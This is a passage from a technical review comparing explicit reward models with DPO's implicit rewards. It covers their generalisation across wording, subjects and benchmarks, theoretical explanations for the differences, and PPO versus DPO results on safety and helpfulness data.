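The source of the labels doesn't seem to matter much either. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and the gap for UltraFeedback lies between the other two. The widest gap, 3.8 points, followed training on HH-RLHF, where an estimated 25–30% of labels are wrong. Explicit reward models would produce this pattern if they coped better with noise, but three datasets that differ in many other ways are very thin evidence, and Lin and colleagues did not vary the noise. The in-distribution tie on HH-RLHF is also hard to interpret. If 25–30% of test labels were reversed at random, even a perfect reward would score only 70–75%, and explicit and implicit rewards both scored about 72%.

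The training settings might have put DPO at a slight disadvantage. Lin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best in-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback, which were one pass over the data for the explicit reward models and two for DPO. A second pass could improve accuracy on pairs similar to the training data while reducing it on others.

Two further tests with Gemma-2B shifted the prompts and the responses separately. For the prompt shift, the researchers trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles, which the same group of labellers had judged. For the response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its prompts for the test, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. The second test fairly closely resembles online training,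 except that the new responses came from different models rather than from the policy itself.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards ranked responses more accurately than implicit rewards when the wording changed, but implicit rewards often did as well or better when the subject changed.

The researchers trained explicit and implicit rewards from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They trained one set on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. To change only the wording of the UltraFeedback test pairs, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For new subjects, they used RewardMATH and the mathematics and code sections of *RewardBench*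 (2024), a public test set for reward models. They tested the rewards trained on RewardMATH with the RewardBench mathematics problems as the change in wording, and with chat and code as the new subjects.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
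| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons on the original test pairs and in all those on the paraphrases. Its lead was 11 points on the paraphrases but only 5 on the Spanish translations and 3 on the French ones. Each test set had 200 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, and the French result could be chance.

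The implicit reward's 10-point lead on new subjects comes entirely from the two RewardBench sections. It scored 73.7% on mathematics, against 51.3% for the explicit reward, and 83.0% on code, against 75.4%. The two kinds tied at 59% on RewardMATH. Training on RewardMATH reversed the result for RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit reward then scored 98.8% and the implicit one was barely better than guessing. Neither kind is therefore simply better at judging mathematics, and the training data matter at least as much as the kind of reward.

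As the bottom row of the table shows, explicit and implicit rewards trained on mathematics were both no better than chance at judging chat. The only meaningful comparison is on code, where the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the explicit reward 60.4%.

In the chat experiment, the explicit rewards beat the implicit ones by nearly 11 points in distribution, which seems to conflict with the tie that Lin and colleagues found. The amount of data may be the reason. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 2,000 in the chat experiment, and made one or two passes over them instead of five. With 2,000 pairs, the explicit rewards did nearly as well as Lin and colleagues' smallest explicit model (75.2% against 77.5%), but the implicit rewards were 10 points below their implicit counterpart. That would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that DPO can need many more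 labels, although the chat experiment and Lin and colleagues' study used different language models and test pairs.

Razin and colleagues also made sure that the explicit and implicit reward models fitted the training labels about equally well, with both ranking more than 99% of training pairs as labelled. Both therefore learned most of any wrong labels in UltraFeedback. So the explicit rewards' lead in this experiment can't be due to underfitting, which Azar and colleagues describe as a safeguard in two-stage RLHF.

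The pattern also held when the researchers changed the learning rate and β for the 8-billion-parameter model. They also tried a third kind of reward, the probability a language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. After training on UltraFeedback, this reward's accuracies on the three tests were 71.4%, 66.6% and 61.6%, close to those of the explicit reward.

### One score for a response or a sum over its tokens

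An explicit reward model gives the whole response one score, while DPO's implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token and subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. To separate these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third, intermediate reward, the sum of the policy's token log-probabilities with no reference model. They trained all three on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries, starting from the same Pythia language model.

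On held-out pairs from the same data, the sequence-level reward model was the most accurate, followed by the token-level reward and then DPO's implicit reward. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' chat results but not with the in-distribution tie that Lin and colleagues found. The evidence about the reference model is also mixed, since Razin and colleagues found much the same pattern for implicit rewards with and without one.

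Swamy and colleagues then used each reward to select the best of N sampled summaries. This is a harder test than ranking prepared pairs, because a larger N gives the reward more chances to overrate a bad summary. The samples came from either the starting model or a DPO policy, and GPT-4o judged the selected summaries. As N grew, the three rewards came to rank in the same order as in the accuracy test.

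The perfect correlation that Swamy and colleagues report covers only three kinds of reward, which would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. They repeated the result with two sources of samples, which makes it more convincing. They also found that a DPO policy's own implicit reward could pick out better summaries from that policy's samples, though it was less useful for judging responses than an explicit reward model trained on the same labels.

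### What the public benchmarks show

Public benchmarks such as RewardBench test many released reward models on the same pairs of responses. Swamy and colleagues cite the explicit models at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard as evidence that explicit models generalise better. But *RewardBench* reports that recent DPO models did well, except on its section of older preference datasets. Released models also differ in size, starting point and training data, so leaderboard rankings can't isolate the effect of the reward type.

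Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B models allow a cleaner comparison on RewardBench because both kinds of reward had the same training data. The explicit reward scored 7 points higher after training on HH-RLHF (68.5% against 61.6%) and 6 points higher after UltraFeedback (69.4% against 63.8%). After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 4 points higher (60.1% against 56.3%), mostly because of a 12-point lead on reasoning problems.

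The strongest evidence in favour of implicit rewards comes from Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark tests whether a reward notices small errors and ignores style. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and an otherwise identical wrong one says entanglement. Each response comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting, so a wrong answer can look more impressive than a right one. The researchers compared explicit reward models with DPO models from the same Tulu 2.5 series, trained on the same four datasets:

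| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, scored without the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward did better on all four, by an average of nearly 4 points. This lead is slightly larger than the explicit reward's lead in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The reference model here has 13 billion parameters, more than any model in the other controlled comparisons, so size could partly explain the result. The test material could too, since mathematics and code are two of the benchmark's four subjects, and Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards did best on those subjects after training on chat. But that pattern isn't reliable, because Lin and colleagues' explicit rewards were ahead on RewardBench's reasoning section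 after training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback.

When the implicit reward was computed without the reference model (last column), every DPO model fell below its explicit counterpart, and two fell below chance. *RewardBench* found a similar drop and adds that the developers of some released DPO models do not clearly document which reference model they used. Swamy and colleagues' token-level reward did better without a reference model, but they also left it out during training, so their result doesn't contradict these. Liu and colleagues trained with the reference model and removed it only for scoring, so the resulting score partly measures how likely the text was before any preference training.

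A newer benchmark favours explicit rewards again. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward can adapt to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and prompts written to make one of them the best fit. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers. Two models from the Tulu 3 series, both with 8 billion parameters and the same underlying language model, allow a fairly direct comparison:

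| Test | Chance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses | 50% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Choosing the best of four | 25% | 39.3% | 31.1% |

The explicit reward was ahead in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Its lead on reasoning doesn't conflict with the *RM-Bench* results, because Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code responses for correctness and varied only their style. However, language models generated all the responses and all the style requests in the prompts, and real users may express their preferences differently. The two rewards also used the same language model but may have been trained on different pairs.

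In the controlled comparisons, explicit rewards were generally better than implicit rewards at judging chat answers, summaries and style, usually by 3 to 10 points. At spotting errors in unfamiliar subjects, implicit rewards did better about as often as they did worse. The models compared had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models, and the results show no consistent trend with size that could be extrapolated to them.

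### Whether higher accuracy gives a better policy

A reward that ranks prepared pairs more accurately may not train a better policy. Liu and colleagues checked this with four explicit reward models, each trained on a different dataset, and the policies PPO trained against them. The policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the reward models' accuracy on *RM-Bench*, but only 0.21 (p = 0.51) with their accuracy on RewardBench.

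A correlation of 0.55 means that accuracy accounts for about 30% of the variation in policy performance, and a correlation of 0.21 means it accounts for about 4%. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only four reward models. Liu and colleagues also chose which accuracy measure to use for each kind of task, which may have inflated the first correlation. A 3-point lead in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a policy will be better.

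Accuracy ignores the size of the differences between scores, called margins, but reinforcement learning can progress faster when a reward separates good and bad responses more widely. In Razin and colleagues' main experiments, explicit rewards had larger average margins than implicit rewards in every category of test, even on new subjects where they were less accurate. The researchers divided each reward's margins by the spread of its scores, so the larger margins don't just reflect a difference in scale.

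In plain DPO, ranking accuracy is even less closely tied to policy quality, because the implicit reward isn't used to score responses during training. A policy could rank other models' answers badly and still write good ones. The reverse also happens. In a small controlled experiment by Razin and colleagues, a model learned to recognise correct solutions almost perfectly without ever producing one. This fits the weak link between ranking accuracy and win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs. Ranking accuracy matters most directly when a reward is used to score responses, as in best-of-N or online DPO. In online DPO, Lin and colleagues also got better policies with the explicit reward than with the implicit one.

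## Why the two kinds of reward generalise differently

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same language model and learn from the same labels with the same loss. If they then rank new responses differently, the difference must come from how each turns the network's output into a score. Researchers have offered three explanations: an implicit reward depends too heavily on particular words, judging a response is easier than writing one, and even a simple reward corresponds to a complicated policy.

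How well a reward generalises also matters when labels are noisy, because a reward that generalises across more pairs can average out random mistakes over more labels.

### Words and meanings

Razin and colleagues work out what a single training step does to the reward of a response outside the training data. A language model turns a text into a hidden representation h, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model combines these numbers using a list of weights u:

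r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

To keep the algebra simple, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only the final layer and leaves the representations fixed. A step on one preference pair then moves u towards the representation of the chosen response and away from that of the rejected one. For an unseen response ȳ to a prompt x̄, the reward changes by

Δr = ηg · [h(x̄, ȳ) · h(x, y⁺) − h(x̄, ȳ) · h(x, y⁻)]

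Here η is the step size, and g is the weight σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The product of two representations is large when they point in similar directions. The reward of ȳ therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one, and the exact words of ȳ affect this change only through h.

An implicit reward comes from next-token probabilities, and the layer that produces them has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Let a be a token in the unseen response and p the model's next-token probabilities at that point. Let b be a token in a training response and q the probabilities there. The gradient of the log-probability of a is (e_a − p)hᵀ, where e_a is a vector with a 1 for token a and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the matching gradient for b gives the similarity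 of the two contexts, h · h′, times a coefficient:

ρ = (e_a − p) · (e_b − q) = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_t p(t)q(t)

The implicit reward of ȳ changes by approximately

Δr ≈ ηgβ² · [sum of ρ(h · h′) over all token pairs from ȳ and y⁺ − the same sum for ȳ and y⁻]

When the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and a token from the chosen response in a similar context raises the reward. When they differ, ρ can be negative, and the reward then falls further as the contexts become more similar. ρ is most negative when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

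Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model answers "yes" or "sure" with probability 0.4 each and "no" or "nope" with probability 0.1 each. A training step on one pair that marks "yes" as better than "no" changes the implicit reward, up to a common factor, by +0.7 for "yes", −1.3 for "no", and −0.3 for both "sure" and "nope". So "sure" loses reward although it means the same as "yes", and it gains nothing relative to "nope". An explicit reward model would raise "sure" above "nope" as long as "sure" is closer than "nope" to "yes" in its representation space.

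Razin and colleagues prove this for the case where representations are fixed, each training response is a single token, training steps are small, and both kinds of reward can rank every training pair correctly. Both then fit the training pairs perfectly. The implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, regardless of the prompts or the quality of the representations. The explicit reward eventually ranks a new pair correctly if the smallest weights that separate every training pair by a margin of at least 1 also rank it correctly. It can still fail if the representations are badly organised.

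Im and Li's guarantee for direct methods is consistent with this, because their theorem covers new prompts with the same two answers as in training, whereas Razin and colleagues test new answers.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that representations are fixed. If training could also change the prompt's representation, a step that favours "yes" over "no" would move it towards the row of weights for "yes". That would also raise "sure" if its row is similar to the row for "yes". Razin and colleagues acknowledge that full training adds terms that depend on the network's architecture, and they rely on experiments to show that these terms do not cancel the effect.

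In the most direct experiment, the researchers trained rewards to prefer agreement to disagreement with statements from a dataset about personality traits. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 for testing, and wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained all the weights of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds, and then tested the rewards on paraphrases.

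| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | Test | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit rewards were consistently scoring disagreement higher in the new wording. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

The choice of paraphrases may have exaggerated this. Both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response would be", and two of the four disagreeing answers in training began with "My judgement". DPO would have made "My" a very unlikely opening, which alone could push the agreeing paraphrases below the disagreeing ones, "I lean toward not really" and "I lean toward nope". The equation for Δr still covers this superficial word cue, but because of it the experiment doesn't show how much reward a response loses merely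 for using synonyms.

The results on ordinary chat data are less clear. After training on UltraFeedback, the rewards had these accuracies on different versions of the same 200 test pairs:

| Version of the responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| English paraphrase | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Spanish translation | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| French translation | 64.5% | 61.6% |

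Paraphrasing reduced the implicit reward's accuracy above chance by 46% and the explicit reward's by 26%, which fits the explanation. Translation into French replaces nearly every word, yet it lowered this measure by only 21% for the implicit reward, compared with 42% for the explicit one. French words rarely compete with English ones for the same place, so translation should not have pushed the implicit reward below chance. But if the implicit reward depended mainly on familiar words, its accuracy should have fallen close to chance. Something else must have carried over, perhaps length, formatting or names. The test set is small, but word cues alone cannot easily explain these figures.

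Most of the explicit reward's lead was already there on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues suggest that new responses from the same dataset resemble the training responses in structure but use different words, so even this test partly changes the wording. Their explanation also predicts only that explicit rewards should have no special advantage on unfamiliar subjects. It doesn't explain why the implicit reward leads on some of them, which they leave to future work.

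The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation, that an implicit reward uses the representation at every token, including those in the middle of a response, where the meaning is still incomplete. They trained an explicit reward on the average of all these representations, and it behaved much like the standard explicit reward. The reward that uses the probability of "Yes" after a question about the response also handled the agree/disagree paraphrases perfectly. It uses the same final layer as an implicit reward, but always for the same output word. The problem therefore seems to come from scoring a response through the probabilities of its own words.

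If an implicit reward model depends more on exact wording than an explicit one does, it would also be worse at averaging out labelling mistakes. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pairs in which one summary contains an invented fact. An explicit reward model can combine the labels from all of them if its representations capture whether a summary contains an invented fact. An implicit reward model would mainly combine labels from pairs with overlapping wording, so it would have fewer correct labels to offset each mistake. This is only a prediction, because Razin and colleagues didn't vary the noise in their labels.

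### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation, that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. In their example of a maze, learning a reward only requires seeing that routes which reach the exit without passing through a wall are better than all others, while learning a policy directly requires data showing the best direction at every point.

This doesn't immediately explain why two networks of the same size would differ. If the reward model and the policy can represent equally many functions, they should need equally many labels by the usual counting arguments. Swamy and colleagues reply that large neural networks tend to find simple functions first, and need less data when the right answer is simple. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the reward model will find it from relatively few comparisons.

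Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that is optimal for this simple reward. Two-stage RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage loses nothing, two-stage RLHF finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the labels. A direct method restricted to the same set would find it too, but they know of no convenient way to restrict it without first training a reward model.

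Their evidence comes from summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models. In best-of-N, a reward model could be much smaller than the policy and still select summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. A much larger one did no better. Judging these summaries apparently doesn't take a large network. This supports only half of the hypothesis, because it doesn't show that a policy has to be more complicated to write good summaries. And even the small reward models started from pretrained language models, which already contained a lot of knowledge about text.

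Swamy and colleagues then tried to make the advantage disappear. They trained a policy with DPO and then gave it a round of online DPO, using a reward model trained on the same labels. This second round had consistently helped in their earlier experiments with ordinary summaries. If the second round helps because judging is easier than writing, it should stop helping when judging is about as hard as writing.

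They first tested this with two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning to write. GPT-4o supplied the labels and judged the results. The extra round raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

The next experiment used longer summaries again but replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. An exact judge would have to know the human summary for every post, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The extra round did not help, but a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

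Both results fit the hypothesis but could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. A reward model that isn't given the human summary can't predict ROUGE-L well on new posts, so its labels may have been too inaccurate to help. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one they found the least evidence against.

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles to test a related idea, that an implicit reward must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds such a route efficiently in every network. If the idea were true, an implicit reward should do badly on this task.

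They first prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank responses perfectly even if the policy almost never generates a correct one. They multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one, but the chance of generating a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy finds one about once in 7 billion attempts at best.

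The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each and tested it on another 200. The implicit reward distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit reward. The researchers then had the DPO-trained policy write one route for each training and test network, and none was a valid cycle. With 1,200 attempts, a success rate below about 1 in 400 can't be ruled out, but the result shows that the policy was far better at judging routes than at writing them.

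This result refutes the crude version of the argument, in which recognising good responses depends on being able to produce them. It does much less damage to Swamy and colleagues' main claim, which is about how good a policy each pipeline can find from a limited number of labels. Direct training produced a model that judged answers almost perfectly but couldn't write a single correct one, which illustrates part of what they describe. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may explain why two-stage RLHF produces better policies. They didn't train a policy against their explicit reward, so nobody knows whether such a policy would have found any cycles.

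However, Swamy and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain why rewards built from token probabilities rank held-out pairs less accurately. The experiment does count against this explanation. Few tasks have a wider gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one, yet the implicit reward was at least as accurate as the explicit one. The main weakness of this evidence is that both rewards were close to 100% accurate. If the implicit reward needed three times as many examples to reach that accuracy, a training set of 1,000 might have been large enough to hide the difference.

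### From a simple reward to a complicated policy

Shi and colleagues explain more precisely why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward. A policy has to choose each token before the later ones are generated, and its probabilities at every step must add up to 1, so it can't ignore the first token and express the whole preference through the last one.

At each step, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a token by exp(q/β) and rescales. Here q is the token's value. For the last token of a response, q is the reward. For any earlier token it is

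q(token) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)]

where the average is over the reference model's choices for the next token. The value of an early token therefore depends on the reward and also on what the reference model is likely to write afterwards.

Suppose a response has an opening and an ending, and its reward depends only on the ending, with 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. After opening A, the reference model writes a good ending 1% of the time. After opening B, it does so 50% of the time. At β = 0.1, the value of A is 0.1 × log(0.01e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 0.54, and the value of B is 0.93. The best policy therefore raises the odds of B against A by a factor of 50, even though people don't care about the opening. A reward model only has to learn which endings are good, while DPO also has to learn how the reference model tends to continue after each opening.

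Swamy and colleagues make the same point in different terms. A policy and its token-level values contain the same information, and converting one into the other takes little more than a logarithm or an exponential. But getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's implicit reward is built from token-level values, so writing it as a reward doesn't make it easier to learn.

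Shi and colleagues then show that the extra complexity can increase the number of labels needed. They analyse two-token responses in which each token has d features but only k of them affect the first token's reward, and they treat the second token's weights as known. Reward model training can search for a small set of relevant features. In DPO, the first token's value also depends on which second token the reference model is likely to produce, and this can make all d features relevant.

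They measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences on the training pairs. With n labels, it shrinks in proportion to

- k log d / n for the reward model, apart from a small term for the chosen confidence level
- d / n for DPO

The limit for DPO applies to any way of fitting the policy, once n is at least roughly d². With 100 features, of which 5 matter, and 10,000 labels, the formulas give an error of 0.0023 for the reward model and 0.01 for DPO, ignoring constants. DPO would need more than four times as many labels to match the reward model's error.

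It is plausible that only a few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Yao and colleagues in which a good reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of the features of a frozen network. The larger problem is finding them. The k log d / n rate comes from a method restricted to k features, and trying every set of 5 features out of 100 would mean checking about 75 million sets. For a more practical method that penalises large weights, Shi and colleagues prove an error of about √(k log d / n), which is 0.048 in this example, worse than DPO's 0.01. Constants aside, it can't be better than DPO's anywhere in the range where the limit for DPO holds, because d/n is at most 1/√n once n reaches d².

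The proof shows an advantage only for a reward model fitted in a way that nobody uses for language models, though the practical method may do better than the proof guarantees. Razin and colleagues similarly object that the result requires unusual reward models and a fitting method tailored to the true reward. Applying the result to ordinary reward models requires assuming, as Swamy and colleagues do, that standard training finds simple rewards by itself.

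Shi and colleagues also derive bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. For two-stage RLHF with the restricted method, the shortfall is at most about √(dk log d / n), and for DPO it is at least about d²/n. With the same numbers, the bounds are 0.48 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. The bounds are equal at about 43,000 labels, and with more labels they no longer show that either method is better.

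In a practical test, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for which answer was better overall and once with labels for which was safer. They cut each dataset to between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs and trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model. With fewer pairs, the explicit reward pulled ahead on both kinds of label. This fits the suggestion that a small training set explains the explicit reward's large lead in Razin and colleagues' chat experiment.

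The experiment supports the claim that an implicit reward needs more labels, but gives little evidence about why. Shi and colleagues didn't check whether the true preferences depended on only a few features. An implicit reward that relied on particular words would also be hurt most by a small dataset, because more of the words in the test responses would be new to it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

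The three explanations are compatible. Shi and colleagues' argument is largely a more precise version of Swamy and colleagues', in which token-level values make the policy more complicated than the reward. The problem with word cues is separate. Razin and colleagues' theorem about it leaves out the complexity of token-level values, because each response is one token long and a token's value is its reward. Shi and colleagues' theorem leaves out the problem with word cues, because it assumes that the policy sees features of each token, so similar words share weights and a lesson about "yes" can carry over to "sure". A DPO-trained language model could suffer from both problems.

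They do make different predictions about when an explicit reward should rank responses more accurately:

| Test | If word cues are the cause | If the policy's complexity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One-word responses, with new words in the test | Explicit reward ahead | Little or no difference |
| Long responses to new prompts, in familiar words | Little or no difference | Explicit reward ahead |
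| Tasks that need more planning | No particular change | Explicit reward's lead grows |
| Far more labels, but still new words in the test | Explicit reward still ahead | Lead disappears |

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment comes close to the second test. Every route uses the same ten point labels, so no response contained an unfamiliar word, and writing a valid route takes a lot of planning. The explicit reward did no better than the implicit one, which supports the word-cue explanation, but the evidence is weak because the scores were so close to 100%.

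The experiment with two-word summaries resembles the first test, and its result suggests the opposite. But Swamy and colleagues measured how often the trained policies won, not how accurately the rewards ranked summaries made of unfamiliar words. To test this properly, researchers could train both kinds of reward on two-word summaries that leave out certain words, then check which reward more accurately ranks summaries made of those words.

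Evidence on the effect of the amount of data is mixed. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their summary comparisons, and online DPO with a reward model beat plain DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate at every size. They expect this lead to vanish with unlimited labels and suggest that even their full dataset was far too small to show this. If so, the constant lead doesn't count for or against their hypothesis.

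Researchers could test the effect of token-level values separately by changing the reference model and keeping the preferences fixed. In the example with two openings, they could fine-tune the reference model until it wrote a good ending equally often after A and after B. The openings would then have the same value, and the policy would have nothing to learn about them. If the implicit reward then generalised as well as the explicit one, the reference model's original behaviour had caused the gap. If it still generalised worse, word cues would be the more likely cause.

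## Whether better policies owe their advantage to the reward model or to fresh samples

Explicit rewards often rank new chat answers and summaries more accurately than implicit ones, but developers mainly want a better policy. If PPO produces one, the reward model may not be the only reason, because PPO differs from plain DPO mainly in using a reward model and in training the policy on fresh responses. These two differences are hard to separate, because fresh responses usually need something to score them. The two methods also use different training algorithms, which matters in some experiments.

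### Responses that nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of what can go wrong without fresh responses. As in Rafailov and colleagues' example with contradictory labels, a prompt has three possible responses and nobody has judged the third. Here the reference model writes the first two with probability 0.5 each and never writes the third, and the only label marks the first response as better than the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

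log(1 + (b/a)^β)

and it reaches its minimum when b = 0, whatever the value of a. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly. PPO can't settle on this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that writes a response the reference model never writes.

They also prove that every policy PPO could end up with minimises the DPO loss, as do some other policies. So if PPO could find a policy that exploits a mistake in the reward model, DPO could find it too. But the theorem doesn't establish which policy training will reach. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in none of the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the damage because PPO applies it to the policy's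 current outputs.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example is too easy because it treats people's preference as certain, which implies an infinite reward gap, and lets DPO be very wrong about the rewards. They construct a case with finite rewards where DPO fails even though its implicit reward is almost exactly right for every response the reference model writes.

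Suppose the first two responses both have a reward of 0, β is 0.1, and the implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 for each. The policy then gives each of them a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.1), or 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. The KL divergence is infinite again. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference model wrote the third response once in a million attempts, the penalty would be only about 0.1, but nearly one in ten of the policy's answers would still be a response that nobody had checked.

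Song and colleagues generalize this in terms of coverage, which they measure by the largest ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the preference data. The guarantee for DPO requires this ratio to be at most C for every possible policy, including one that always produces the reference model's least likely response. The guarantee for two-stage RLHF requires such a limit only for policies fairly close to the reference model. If the learned reward has an average squared error of ε on the reference model's responses, the shortfall in both cases is at most proportional to C√ε, but C for RLHF is never larger than C for DPO and can be much smaller.

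RLHF keeps the policy close to the reference model because the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between −R and R, the trained policy can beat the reference model's average score by at most 2R. The reference model has no KL penalty, so if the trained policy's penalty exceeded 2R, it would do worse than the reference model on the RLHF objective. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, so the divergence is at most 2R/β.

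However, finite rewards hardly restrain the policy when β is small. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can still be enormous, and they assume that it is reasonably small. They also note that RLHF would fail just as badly if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score, which developers prevent by clipping or normalising scores. In this theory, which does not involve label noise, the advantage therefore comes partly from the reward model, because its scores are bounded, and partly from fresh responses, because the KL penalty has to be measured on them.

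### Safety and dialogue

Xu and colleagues then compared PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on a public set of instructions called Alpaca. Scoring models that played no part in training measured the results:

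| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
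| Online DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

(Helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's developers released.)

Much of the gap between 99.5% and 55.4% came from a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the dataset brought it closer to the data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe then improved both safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues regard such pairs as noisy or controversial, which makes sense because even the chosen response is one the policy shouldn't write. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe also removed the labels for helpfulness, which would explain why helpfulness fell.

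PPO reached 99.5% without any filtering. The reward model may have filtered out the bad pairs, as the buffer view suggests, but PPO's fresh responses could also explain the result. Xu and colleagues did not try PPO on the filtered data, so we can't tell whether noisy pairs hurt PPO less than they hurt DPO.

The online DPO runs, which used a learned reward model as the judge, are more informative. Their safety rate reached 99.7% in the second round, so PPO itself wasn't necessary for safety. However, their helpfulness stayed near −3, while PPO reached 4.47 from the same fine-tuned model. Both methods had a reward model and fresh responses, so neither factor can explain the difference in helpfulness. PPO may have done better because it uses the size of the gap between scores, which a preference pair leaves out, or because the settings suited it better.

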